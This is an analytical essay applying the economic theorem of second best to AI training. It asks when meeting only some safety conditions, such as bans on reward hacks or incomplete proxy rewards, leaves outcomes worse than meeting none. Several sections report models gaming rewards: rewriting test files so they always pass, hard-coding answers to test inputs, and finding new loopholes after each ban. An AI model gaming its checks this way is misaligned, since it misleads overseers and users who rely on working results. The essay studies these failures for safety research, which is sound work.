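# When meeting only some safety conditions in AI training is worse than meeting none

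## What it means for partial safety to be worse than none

In AI training, a system is partially safe when it meets some but not all of the safety conditions its designers wanted. A safety condition is a requirement on the system or its training, such as that the system does not cheat on tests or do damage outside its task. Conditions can be yes-or-no or matters of degree. Developers rarely meet all of them, because some are hard to write down and others are hard to check. A system that meets half of the conditions is often at least as safe as one that meets none, but in some circumstances it is less safe.

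The theorem of second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956, describes a similar problem in economics. When one condition for the best outcome can't be met, the next-best outcome may require departing from other conditions too. Hardly anyone has applied the theorem directly to AI training, so the connection is mostly an inference, which has to start from how training works.

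### Training on a score

Developers of large language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it) usually finish training with reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, some procedure gives it a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Repeated many times, this amounts to a search for whatever behaviour scores best. The resulting rule for which output to produce in each situation is the model's policy.

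The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three common sources of the score. People can compare pairs of answers, and developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would favour. Another AI system can make the comparisons instead. An automatic check, such as a set of tests for a piece of code, can also provide the score. Fitting a reward function to human judgements or behaviour, instead of writing it by hand, is called reward learning.

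Each of these scores is a proxy, a measurable score that training maximises in place of an outcome's true value. The true value is how good the outcome is by the standard people care about, whether or not anyone can measure it. Wang and colleagues write the difference as Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), where x is the prompt, y the output, r\* the true value and r̃ the proxy. Training raises r̃ and has no access to r\*. Early on, the two tend to rise together. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs unlike those on which developers fitted the score, and there the proxy can stay high while true value falls. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

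*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in which both the proxy and the true value are easy to compute. A model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can also edit the file that tests its answer. The proxy is 1 if the test passes, and the true value is 1 if the arithmetic is right. A model that rewrites the test so that it always passes scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true value. One mid-sized model was fine-tuned on examples, about 1.2 percent of which contained such cheating, and then trained with reinforcement learning on the proxy. It went on to cheat this way in over 96 percent of final evaluations. But of eight models that skipped the fine-tuning and went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

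A proxy can also mislead without any tampering. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal occurs. Leaving something out of a score is therefore sometimes harmless, but finding out requires comparing the actual options.

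Better reward models would in principle solve the problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) described whether they could do so in practice as one of the biggest open questions, and it still looks open. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave recent models text versions of some classic safety tests. The models earned high visible reward while doing worse on safety objectives that the reward did not reflect, and further training on the visible reward widened the gap.

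### Constraints and combined objectives

When developers cannot fix the score itself, they can forbid particular ways of earning it. Such a ban is a constraint, a limit the trained system must respect while it maximises its score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a constraint used in training on software tasks. The score still came from tests, but when a submission passed them, a second model inspected it for evidence of reward hacking, and any submission it classed as a successful hack received zero reward.

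A softer form penalises departures from the starting model. In training on human preferences, developers commonly maximise the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the starting model. The divergence measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. A small β leaves training nearly free to optimise the proxy, while a large β keeps the new model close to the starting model.

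Developers may also use multi-objective training, which scores each action separately on several objectives. The designer then needs a rule for choosing an action from these scores. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert describe the usual options in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*. The designer can add the scores with weights, require a minimum on one objective while maximising another, or rank the objectives so that a higher one always takes precedence. The three researchers hope each objective will act as a safeguard against the others. For example, a plan that made people happy by confining them would score well on happiness but badly on autonomy, so it would not be chosen. They acknowledge that nobody has a settled way to put different objectives on a common scale, so one may dominate the others, and that having more objectives may not make the system's behaviour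 easier to predict.

A commenter on that essay made the simpler point that under a fixed rule for combining the values, the agent still maximises one score, though a more complicated one. If an objective is missing from the list or poorly measured, the combined score is also a proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object to constraints on similar grounds in *Correlated Proxies*. They argue that constraints can stop misbehaviour, but replace the difficulty of writing a good reward function with that of writing good constraints and weights.

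### A ban that makes the outcome worse

An invented example shows how a constraint can do harm. A system has three available strategies and picks the one with the highest proxy score.

| Strategy | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 5 | +5 |
| Crude shortcut | 8 | −2 |
| Subtle shortcut | 7 | −10 |

In a programming task, the crude shortcut might be to overwrite the test file, which someone soon notices. The subtle one might be to write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the right answers only for those, so customers come to rely on software that does not work. The designers can ban either shortcut, both or neither.

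| Banned | Strategy chosen | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Crude shortcut | −2 |
| Crude shortcut only | Subtle shortcut | −10 |
| Subtle shortcut only | Crude shortcut | −2 |
| Both shortcuts | Honest work | +5 |

Banning only the crude shortcut lowers true value by 8 points, but the same ban raises it by 7 points if the subtle shortcut is already banned. Banning only the subtle shortcut changes nothing, because the system was not using it. The effect of each ban therefore depends on which others are in force, and the theory of yes-or-no conditions makes this dependence precise.

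Now suppose the system maximised true value itself. It would do honest work from the start, and no ban could improve on that. In general, removing options from a system that maximises true value either leaves its best option available or forces it to choose a worse one. A constraint can raise true value only if the system maximises something else, such as a proxy score. The ban then moves the system to the permitted option with the next-highest proxy score, and the proxy scores do not determine whether that option has more or less true value than the banned one.

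In the example, banning only the crude shortcut does harm because the subtle shortcut both outscores honest work and has a lower true value than the crude one. If the subtle shortcut had scored 4 instead of 7, the ban would have produced honest work and a true value of +5. If it had scored 7 but had a true value of −1, the ban would have helped a little.

The closest precedent for the example is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. It describes an AI that is meant to make humans happy and plans to give them heroin. When the programmers add a penalty for that, the plan changes to cocaine, then to a drug that is not on the list, then to paying humans to administer the heroin. Each time, the system chooses the option closest to the old plan that the penalty doesn't cover. According to the entry, this pattern is likely when the system searches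 for options by their consequences, the options are too many and varied to list, and the designers cannot state exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square would hold because the designers could check every other square.

This argument predicts that the replacement will be *similar* to the banned plan, which would make the ban useless but not necessarily harmful. To conclude that the ban is harmful, we must also assume that the replacement is worse. *Absolutist AI* (2023) favours absolute prohibitions as a failsafe, but argues that they should be well articulated because a system may otherwise find loopholes as bad as the forbidden act or worse.

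One reply beneath the Arbital entry doubted that anyone would build such a system, because maximising a score minus some improvised penalties seemed clearly bound to fail. That doubt was not entirely right. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes training with much the same structure, using a test score with detected cheats ruled out, although the developers also ran submissions in a separate environment and removed material that could have exposed the reference solution.

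There is some experimental evidence that banning one loophole leads a model to find others. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them from real regulations with later fixes removed. A model earned reward for good outcomes under the rules. After each round, the researchers' procedure added a written rule against every successful loophole, and strategies that broke a listed rule earned nothing. In five environments that ran for 100 rounds, the model kept finding new loopholes to the end, and its later strategies often used the old mechanism while looking more compliant. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. The simulator and the judge were themselves language models, and the study did not compare the harm done with and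 without the added rules, so it does not show whether the later loopholes were worse.

*Countdown-Code* provides evidence on the other side. When Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward whenever they detected cheating, cheating fell and true performance recovered. Every cheat in that environment involves editing a file, so a simple file comparison catches them all and leaves the model no subtle shortcut to switch to. This corresponds to the row of the table with both bans. They also tried prohibiting cheating in the prompt. The strictest version suppressed cheating too, but true performance dropped to zero, so a lower rate of cheating does not prove a better outcome.

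### Three claims that people run together

The phrase "partial safety can backfire" covers at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

The *optimality claim* is that once one condition fails, meeting the others in full may no longer be the best choice. In the example, if the designers cannot ban the subtle shortcut, they do best to leave the crude one alone and accept −2. Economists would call that the second best, meaning the best outcome available when at least one condition cannot be met. The +5 from both bans is the first best. The optimality claim can hold even when meeting the other conditions in full is better than meeting none. Suppose a penalty yields a true value of 0 when absent, 3 at half strength and 2 at full strength. Full strength is then worse than half strength but better than no penalty.

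The *more-is-worse claim* is that meeting one more condition, while another is still unmet, can lower true value. The claim is only about that one step. If true value is −10 with no safeguards, +4 with one and +1 with two, adding the second safeguard does harm, but the designers are still far better off than with none.

The *worse-than-none claim* is that meeting some conditions can give lower true value than meeting none, as in the drop from −2 to −10. Any such case must contain a more-is-worse step, because adding conditions one at a time cannot end below the starting value unless at least one addition lowers it. But a more-is-worse step does not always produce a worse-than-none case, as the system at +1 shows. *AI Safety* (2024) reaches a worse-than-none conclusion through a different argument, using the example of a climber whose chalk only lets her get higher before she falls.

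All of these differ from the more familiar complaint that partial safety is not *enough*. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, from If Anyone Builds It, holds that a partially aligned superintelligent system would still be likely to cause catastrophe. That may be true even if every added safeguard makes catastrophe a little less likely.

### Two meanings of "none"

The claim that partial safety is worse than none also needs a baseline, because "none" can mean either the same training without the safety conditions or no optimisation at all. Suppose that in the three-strategy example, leaving the system untrained gives a true value of 0. Training without safeguards gives −2, and training with only the crude shortcut banned gives −10, which is worse than both baselines. If the subtle shortcut instead had a true value of −1, the same ban would raise the result from −2 to −1, which is better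 than training without safeguards but worse than not training.

By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, the one the designers had before they optimised the proxy. They measured true reward in several simulations, including self-driving car control in traffic, pandemic lockdown policy and insulin dosing for diabetes. The table gives their median results for the base policy, for training on the proxy without a safeguard, and for the same training with the usual KL penalty at its best setting. Values closer to zero are better.

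| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no safeguard | Proxy with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 |

The penalty does much better than training without a safeguard in all three settings, but it clearly improves on the base policy only in traffic. In the insulin simulation, its median is slightly below the base policy's, but the gap is far smaller than the variation between runs, so the result is best treated as a tie. A different penalty, applied to the situations the policy reaches as well as the actions it takes, brought the insulin result to −47.6, better than both the base policy and training without a safeguard.

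The relevant baseline depends on the decision. A company that will train the system regardless needs to know whether a safeguard improves on training without it, while someone deciding whether to train it at all needs to compare training with the safeguard to leaving things as they are. To assess any theorem, experiment or accident cited against partial safety, we therefore need to know which of the three claims it supports and against which baseline.

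## The economists' theorem of second best and how far it carries over

By the 1950s economists could state the conditions under which an economy uses its resources as well as possible, and they knew that no real economy met them all. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's theorem of second best showed that when some of the conditions can't be met, meeting more of the others doesn't necessarily improve the outcome, so the obvious advice to meet as many as possible doesn't hold in general.

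The political theorist Robert Goodin illustrated the idea with a car. Your ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, but the dealer has none. You may prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes, which shares none of the ideal car's three features, to a new silver Ford, which shares two. That surprises few people, since hardly anyone cares about colour as much as make. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, points out that the theorem covers cases where the result is less obvious. In these cases, every quantity varies smoothly and a small change in any of them changes the outcome only slightly, so getting closer to the ideal seems safe. Yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a car is silver, need a separate treatment.

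### How the proof works

Wiens's reconstruction of the proof starts with n quantities, x₁ to xₙ. A function F gives the value of each combination, and the equation G = 0 describes which combinations are possible. In the economic version, the quantities are amounts of goods, F is the welfare of society and G describes what the economy can produce. The task is to make F as large as possible while keeping G = 0.

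The standard method is to form the expression F − λG, where λ is an unknown number, and set its rate of change with respect to each quantity to zero. Write Fᵢ and Gᵢ for the rates at which F and G change as xᵢ rises. Then Fᵢ = λGᵢ for every quantity. Dividing each of these equations by the last one removes λ:

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ

The left side is the rate at which society could swap good i for good n without being better or worse off. The right side is the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. If the two rates differed, producers could raise welfare by making a little more of one good and a little less of the other, so at the best outcome the rates must match for every pair. These equations are the theorem's conditions, and they concern rates of exchange between goods rather than amounts of any one good.

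Now suppose one of them cannot hold, perhaps because a monopolist charges more than a good costs to make. Lipsey and Lancaster represent the failure like this, with k standing for any number other than 1:

F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ

The task is now to maximise F subject to both G = 0 and this new restriction. The method is the same as before, but it needs a second unknown number, µ, for the new restriction, and β takes the place of λ. The equation for each quantity becomes Fᵢ = βGᵢ + µHᵢ, where Hᵢ is the rate at which the gap between the two sides of the new restriction changes as xᵢ rises. Dividing by the last equation gives:

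Fᵢ/Fₙ = (Gᵢ/Gₙ) × [1 + µHᵢ/(βGᵢ)] / [1 + µHₙ/(βGₙ)]

The old condition for goods i and n survives only if the added fraction equals 1. That happens if µ is zero, which means that the forced failure costs nothing, or if Hᵢ/Gᵢ happens to equal Hₙ/Gₙ. Usually neither is true. Each quantity now affects the outcome in two ways, through its own contribution to value and through its effect on the forced mismatch, and the old conditions allow only for the first. So, in Lipsey and Lancaster's words, "the other Paretian conditions, although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". (Paretian conditions are the matching rates above, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.)

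### Meeting more conditions or fewer

The proof establishes the optimality claim but not the worse-than-none claim. Nor did Lipsey and Lancaster say that meeting more conditions usually does harm; whether it helps or harms depends on the case. In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, Lipsey (2007) explains that he and Lancaster thought applying first-best rules one market at a time was not guaranteed to improve things. Pareto and Paul Samuelson had already observed that once some conditions fail, there is no reason to presume that meeting others will help.

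One case in the 1956 article concerns a small country that makes good X, which is untaxed, and imports goods Y and Z. The country cannot change its import duty on Z. The first-best rule is to set no duty on Y, which would be right if there were no other distortions, but the duty on Z makes that rule wrong in three situations. If people treat Y as a substitute for both X and Z, the best duty on Y is between zero and the duty on Z. If they tend to use Y together with X, the best duty on Y is higher than the duty on Z. If they tend to use Y together with Z, the best policy is to subsidise Y.

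In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) calculated figures for an economy of this kind. The government can choose the tax on Z but cannot change the tax on Y, and the three goods matter equally to welfare.

| Tax on Y, which the government cannot change | Best tax on Z | Abolishing the tax on Z lowers welfare if that tax is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 26.1% | 61.0% |

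The tax on Y makes people buy too little Y and too much of everything else. A moderate tax on Z pushes some of their spending back towards Y, and abolishing it removes that correction. Suppose the tax on Y is 100 percent and the tax on Z is 50 percent, so that neither good meets its first-best condition. Abolishing the tax on Z meets one of the two conditions but leaves the country worse off. If both taxes start at 100 percent, though, abolishing the one on Z helps. Even within one economy, then, whether meeting one condition is worse than meeting neither depends on how far each was from being met at the start. Lipsey concluded that applying first-best rules in such circumstances can be seriously harmful, but his figures show only the range of taxes over which it does harm, not how much.

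The algebra does not require the quantities to be economic goods. Lipsey and Lancaster remarked in a note that their theory covers all maximisation problems, and Wiens builds his paper on that remark. He argues that the theorem may matter wherever people judge options by combining several criteria that trade off against one another. He mentions computer science, particularly the optimisation of algorithms, as a likely field, but leaves the application to others.

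Training on several weighted objectives closely fits the theorem's form, although this parallel is an inference, not a published result. A tax that doubles the price of Y changes people's choices exactly as halving the weight they put on Y would. Suppose a training run pursues three objectives that compete for limited resources, and gives the second half its true weight. This might happen because the only available score for that objective is too weak and the developers cannot strengthen it. If the objectives behave like the goods in Lipsey's calculation, the best weight for the third is about 0.79 of its true weight, and any weight between 0.62 and 1 times the true one does better than the true one. Developers who raised the third weight from within this range to its true level would lower the true value achieved, because the system would put more effort into the third objective and less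 into the second, which it already neglects.

How we list the conditions matters, as an extreme version of the example shows. If the run gave all three objectives half their true weights, it would choose the same behaviour as with the correct weights, because only the proportions matter. Correcting two of the three weights would then be worse than correcting none. But the theorem's conditions concern proportions, so the uncorrected run already meets all of them, even though every individual weight is wrong.

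### Conditions that do not interact

Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston pointed out in 1965 that the theorem does not apply where the economy is separable, meaning roughly that what happens in one part does not affect the right choice in another. Lipsey agrees, and says that he and Lancaster had assumed that everything depended on everything else in order to rule such cases out. He adds that he knows of few, if any, cases where someone has demonstrated separability in a real economy. Later work, including a 1991 article by Charles Blackorby, Russell Davidson and William Schworm, stated the exception precisely. As Wiens reports it, the first-best conditions carry over if and only if both F and G meet certain separability requirements, and it would be surprising if they did in an economy with thousands of products.

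Goods can interact even when welfare and the limit on production are both simple sums, so sums alone don't make a problem "separable". In Lipsey's tax calculation, the welfare function is a sum with one term for each good, and the limit on production is also a sum. The best tax on Z is still not zero, because the goods draw on the same resources and more Z means less of X or Y.

In the formula for the second best, a plain sum gives only partial protection. It makes Hᵢ zero for every good outside the failing pair, so any two of those goods keep the right ratio to each other. But Hₙ is generally not zero, so the added fraction differs from 1 whenever a good outside the pair is compared with good n. In training, adding scores together likewise does not make the objectives independent if one model with limited capacity has to serve all of them.

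A 2022 blog post, *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, suggests a more general way around the theorem. If we describe outcomes by the things that are good in themselves, the values of those goods may add up, and more of each may always be better. The best attainable outcome is then also the closest to the ideal, as measured in those goods. It may not be the closest when measured in other quantities. For example, if the ideal amount of something is 7 but we can only have less than 6, the best amount might be 2. This approach helps only if we can measure those goods directly. Safety conditions on training rarely do, since they mostly concern things developers want for their effects.

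### When one condition falls short

The strength of the interaction decides whether partial safety is merely imperfect or worse than nothing, and two conditions are enough to find the point where one turns into the other. Let x be how accurate a system's explanations are and y how clear they are, each measured so that 1 is the level its designers want and 0 means that they have done nothing about it. Let true value be

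V = −(x−1)² − (y−1)² − 2c(x−1)(y−1)

with c somewhere between −1 and 1. The best possible outcome is V = 0, when x and y are both 1. The first two terms penalise each shortfall separately and the last makes them interact. If c is negative, two shortfalls together do less damage than the separate penalties would suggest. That is plausible here, because a muddled false explanation may mislead fewer people than a clear one.

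Suppose the designers cannot improve accuracy, so x stays at 0. Then V = −1 − (y−1)² + 2c(y−1), which is highest at y = 1 + c. The table compares that choice with full clarity and with doing nothing about clarity.

| c | Best y | V at the best y | V at y = 1 | V at y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.36 | −1 | −0.4 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.91 | −1 | −1.4 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
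| 0.3 | 1.3 | −0.91 | −1 | −2.6 |

When c is −0.8, making the explanations fully clear lowers true value from −0.4 to −1, so meeting one condition is worse than meeting neither. When c is −0.3, the best clarity is still below 1, so the optimality claim holds, but full clarity is much better than none. Full clarity becomes worse than none when c falls below −0.5. When c is 0, the conditions do not interact and the designers should aim for y = 1. When c is positive, they should go past 1 to make up for the shortfall in the other quantity.

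Writing V in terms of the two shortfalls, p = 1 − x and q = 1 − y, also shows why the threshold is at c = −0.5. V equals −½(1+c)(p+q)² − ½(1−c)(p−q)², where the first term penalises the total shortfall and the second penalises a mismatch between the two. At c = −0.5 the mismatch counts three times as heavily as the total, and partial safety is worse than none in this example only if the mismatch counts for more than that. The optimality claim requires only some interaction, so evidence for that claim is little help in deciding whether to drop a safeguard.

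In the same example, fixing one fault later can make the result worse. Suppose c is again −0.8 and the designers have sensibly chosen y = 0.2. If the explanations are then made fully accurate, x goes from 0 to 1, but unless y also changes, true value falls from −0.36 to −0.64. This happens because the low clarity was offsetting the inaccurate explanations, and once they are accurate, it only reduces true value. Raising y to 1 at the same time would bring V to 0.

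### Which failures set off the theorem

The example fixes the level of x, whereas Lipsey and Lancaster assume that a ratio is wrong. Wiens thinks this difference matters. He complains that political theorists invoke the theorem whenever any ideal condition fails, and argues that its warning against approximating the ideal applies only when the balance between two quantities is wrong. If resources become scarcer, or one quantity reaches a ceiling, he expects the best response to be an unsurprising adjustment.

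For a ceiling, the algebra partly supports Wiens. A ceiling on x₁ involves no other quantity, so the matching-rates conditions among the others keep their form. Likewise, the rule "raise clarity until a little more makes no difference" remains correct when accuracy is stuck at 0. But with c = −0.8, following that rule now leads to y = 0.2 instead of 1, and designers who had written down "y should be 1" would do worse than if they had ignored clarity. Developers tend to write safety conditions as levels, such as a maximum error rate or a fixed penalty. Wiens's restriction protects rules about margins, so it helps developers less than it might help a political philosopher.

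His own illustration of the theorem has a flaw, at least in the manuscript of May 2019. It concerns an imaginary society with levels of equality (e), freedom (f) and security (s). The value of the society is e × f × s, and the three levels must satisfy f + e²s² = 1. Wiens finds the ideal at e = s ≈ 0.76 and f ≈ 0.67, and derives two ratios that describe it:

f/s = 2se² and f/e = 2es²

He then supposes that the first ratio has to be twice as large, so that f/s = 4se². He writes that nothing prevents the society from keeping the second ratio, yet the best society still possible under this constraint does not keep it.

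But the two ratios are the same equation. Multiply the first by s and the second by e, and both become f = 2e²s². Forcing f to equal 4e²s² therefore makes the second ratio impossible to keep. The forced ratio and the limit on resources together require f = 0.8 and es ≈ 0.45, so all the societies that satisfy both have the same value and there is nothing left to optimise. This shows the second condition becoming unattainable, whereas the theorem's distinctive claim is that it stays attainable but stops being desirable. Lipsey's tax figures are a better illustration, because the government there could set the tax on Z to zero but does better if it doesn't.

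The example of a ceiling has a similar problem. Wiens limits equality to 0.6, below its ideal level of 0.76, and concludes that the ratio of freedom to equality must depart from the ideal formula. In this society, however, equality and security matter only through their product, and every combination with es ≈ 0.58 is equally good. With e at 0.6 and s at about 0.96, the society is exactly as valuable as the original ideal and satisfies both ratios. The ceiling doesn't lower the best achievable value, so the example cannot show how to respond to a ceiling that does. Neither mistake affects Lipsey and Lancaster's proof or Wiens's broader point that their theorem is about optimisation in general. But both show how easily a condition that looks separate can turn out to be the same as another, which is worth checking for in any list of safety conditions.

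### Acting without knowing the interaction

To use the theorem, designers need to know how their conditions interact, and they often don't. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng addressed this problem in *Towards a Theory of Third-Best*, first published in 1977. He argued that policymakers in "informational poverty", who cannot tell in which direction the best setting lies, should stick to the first-best rule. He assumed that each further step away from the best setting does more damage than the one before. A step in the wrong direction then does more harm than an equal step in the right direction does good, so if both directions are equally likely to be right, policymakers should not depart from the rule.

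The accuracy and clarity example behaves as Ng would expect. Suppose x is stuck at 0 and the designers think c is as likely to be 0.8 as −0.8. The interaction then averages to zero, so the expected value of V is −1 − (y−1)², which is highest at y = 1. Full clarity gives −1 in either case. Doing nothing about clarity gives −3.6 if c is 0.8 and −0.4 if it is −0.8, an average of −2. So the mere possibility that a safeguard will backfire is a poor reason to leave it out.

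Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, objects to the assumption that each increase in a tax does more harm than the last without limit. If that were true, a large enough tax on peanuts could reduce a whole community's welfare to zero. The harm actually levels off as people stop buying peanuts, and in that range a small change in a random direction reduces harm on average. It is unclear how often this matters. In Lipsey's 2012 calculations, the best tax on Z was 4.6 percent when Y was taxed at 10 percent, and the harm began to level off only when the tax on Z reached about 94 percent.

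Lipsey also objects that Ng's argument starts from an economy that already follows the first-best rule, which no real policymaker has. If the current tax is 20 percent and nobody knows whether the best tax is higher or lower, then by the same reasoning, it should stay at 20 percent. Lipsey (2017) concludes that if we do not know enough to decide what to do, we should do nothing. In *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng agree that both theories are formally correct. They still disagree about where Ng's applies, and Lipsey confines it to cases where the first-best rule is already in force.

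Whether Lipsey or Ng is right about a given safeguard depends on what the designers don't know. With c equal to 0.8 or −0.8, the best clarity is either 1.8 or 0.2. Designers who start at y = 1 cannot tell which way to move, so both economists would tell them to stay. Designers who start at y = 0 know that they should move up, even if they know nothing about the sign of c, so Lipsey's case for the status quo does not apply to them. A developer with no safeguard in place will often be in that position, since the level of a safeguard usually can't go below zero. But Ng's argument holds only if the designers' ignorance is evenly balanced. If they have a specific reason to think that the interaction is harmful, as they do when clear explanations are false, the presumption in favour of the safeguard weakens and may disappear.

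Lipsey treats departures from competitive markets as undesirable until someone gives good reasons for them, and he does not think the theorem alone justifies an intervention. He does think economists can still make useful improvements in particular cases. In his 2007 *Reflections*, he argues that this is easier when the aim is narrower than everyone's welfare, such as cutting emissions by a given amount at the lowest cost, because advisers can then check the result directly. Similarly, a developer should be able to check directly whether a new penalty reduces one kind of error, though this would not show what else the penalty does.

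### Whether comparing answers avoids the problem

One response to second-best problems is to stop aiming at an ideal. Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, argues that these problems mainly trouble designers who start with a picture of perfect justice and try to get closer to it. He finds many examples in earlier work on fairness in machine learning. In a just world race would be irrelevant to most decisions, so some designers built models that did not use it. The models could still get much the same information from data such as postcodes and employment histories, and removing race from the data made it harder for developers to detect and correct the unfair patterns. The models were closer to the ideal in one respect and could be less fair as a result.

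Pattison considers training on human preferences "much more resistant" to this objection. Annotators only pick the better of two answers. Nobody has to say what a perfect answer would be, so nobody can go wrong by approximating it one feature at a time.

The argument works when an annotator compares whole outcomes and fails when the annotator compares only a single condition, even though neither comparison involves an ideal. In the earlier example of the system whose explanations are inaccurate, x is 0 and c is −0.8. An annotator who could judge each explanation by all its consequences would prefer a clarity of 0.2 to a clarity of 1, and would even prefer 0 to 1. Training on those choices would move the system towards the second best without anyone having to calculate it. If the annotator is told to judge only which explanation is clearer, they pick the higher y every time, training pushes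 clarity to 1, and true value ends up at −1.

Pattison describes practices of both sorts. Annotators compare complete answers, but developers also patch failures one by one as users discover them after release, and they write policies as lists of things the model must avoid. He counts the patching as further evidence that alignment proceeds without ideals, and he may be right. But patching also closely resembles the piecemeal policy that Lipsey and Lancaster had in mind, because each patch deals with one fault and leaves the others as they were.

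Even when people compare complete answers, they may not be comparing outcomes. Someone reading two explanations can see which is clearer but may be unable to tell which is true, and will then reward clarity by default. Economists describe a similar problem with employees whose pay depends only on the tasks their employer can measure. Comparisons also go out of date. If annotators rightly prefer guarded, less polished explanations from an inaccurate system, the reward model learns a preference that becomes harmful once the system is accurate, and the developers would have to collect the judgements again.

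## Reward functions that leave out part of what people value

Most rewards, like one that covers clarity but not truth, leave out some of what people value, because designers can't list or measure all of it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when maximising such a reward leaves people worse off than they were at the start. As in Lipsey and Lancaster's economy, the things people value compete for the same resources, but here the reward gives some of them no weight.

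### Why the omitted values fall

In the model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and its true value to people, U, rises with each of them. A function C, which also rises with every attribute, measures how much of a shared stock of resources a state uses, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The designers give the system a proxy for U that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others. The system then changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and moves the proxy towards its highest reachable value.

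Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy covers. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final. The system need not be hostile to the omitted attribute, because lowering it is only a way to free resources.

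Gains elsewhere could make up for this loss. A second theorem gives the condition under which they don't. The condition is that, for every level of true value u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, if we push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. When the condition holds, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually lowers true value to u or below, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. When the condition fails, a system can maximise at least one incomplete proxy while true value keeps returning to some fixed level.

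Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra true value from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources it uses. The condition is met if three things are true:

- each sensitivity never rises, and shrinks towards zero, as its attribute grows
- U and C are both sums with one term per attribute
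- a further unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources

Without diminishing returns, the harm can disappear. If true value were a + b + c and the three could total at most 3, moving a unit from b to a would leave true value unchanged, and a proxy that covered only a would do people no harm.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Each increase in an attribute therefore uses more of the 100 than the last. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3, while raising it from 9 to 10 uses 19. When the website optimizes a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it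 began. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

### A worked example with three attributes

A smaller example with three attributes, a, b and c, allows exact figures. Let true value be U = ln a + ln b + ln c. Each further unit of an attribute adds less to U than the one before, and U falls steeply as any attribute nears zero. The attributes can add up to at most 3, and none can go below 0.01. Each starts at 0.9, so their sum starts a tenth below the limit. Each proxy is the sum of the logarithms of the attributes it covers.

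| Proxy covers | Final a | Final b | Final c | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.32 |
| a | 2.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −8.12 |
| a and b | 1.495 | 1.495 | 0.01 | −3.80 |
| a, b and c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both incomplete proxies leave people far worse off than no optimisation, but each added attribute helps. If a is the task and including b and including c are the two safety conditions, meeting one condition raises true value from −8.12 to −3.80. The example therefore supports the claim that meeting only some conditions is worse than meeting none if "none" means no optimisation, but contradicts it if "none" means the same training without the safety conditions. A company that has already decided to maximise something should add b to the reward even if it can't add c.

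Covering one more attribute can't do harm as long as true value is a sum of this kind and the proxy correctly values the attributes it covers. The attributes the proxy still omits end at their minimum whether or not it covers the extra one. The system could still leave the newly covered attribute at its minimum, so it does otherwise only if that makes true value higher.

Even the comparison with no optimisation depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In the next table, only the minimum changes, and the starting value is still −0.32.

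| Minimum for each attribute | Proxy covers a | Proxy covers a and b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −8.12 | −3.80 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.24 | −0.08 |

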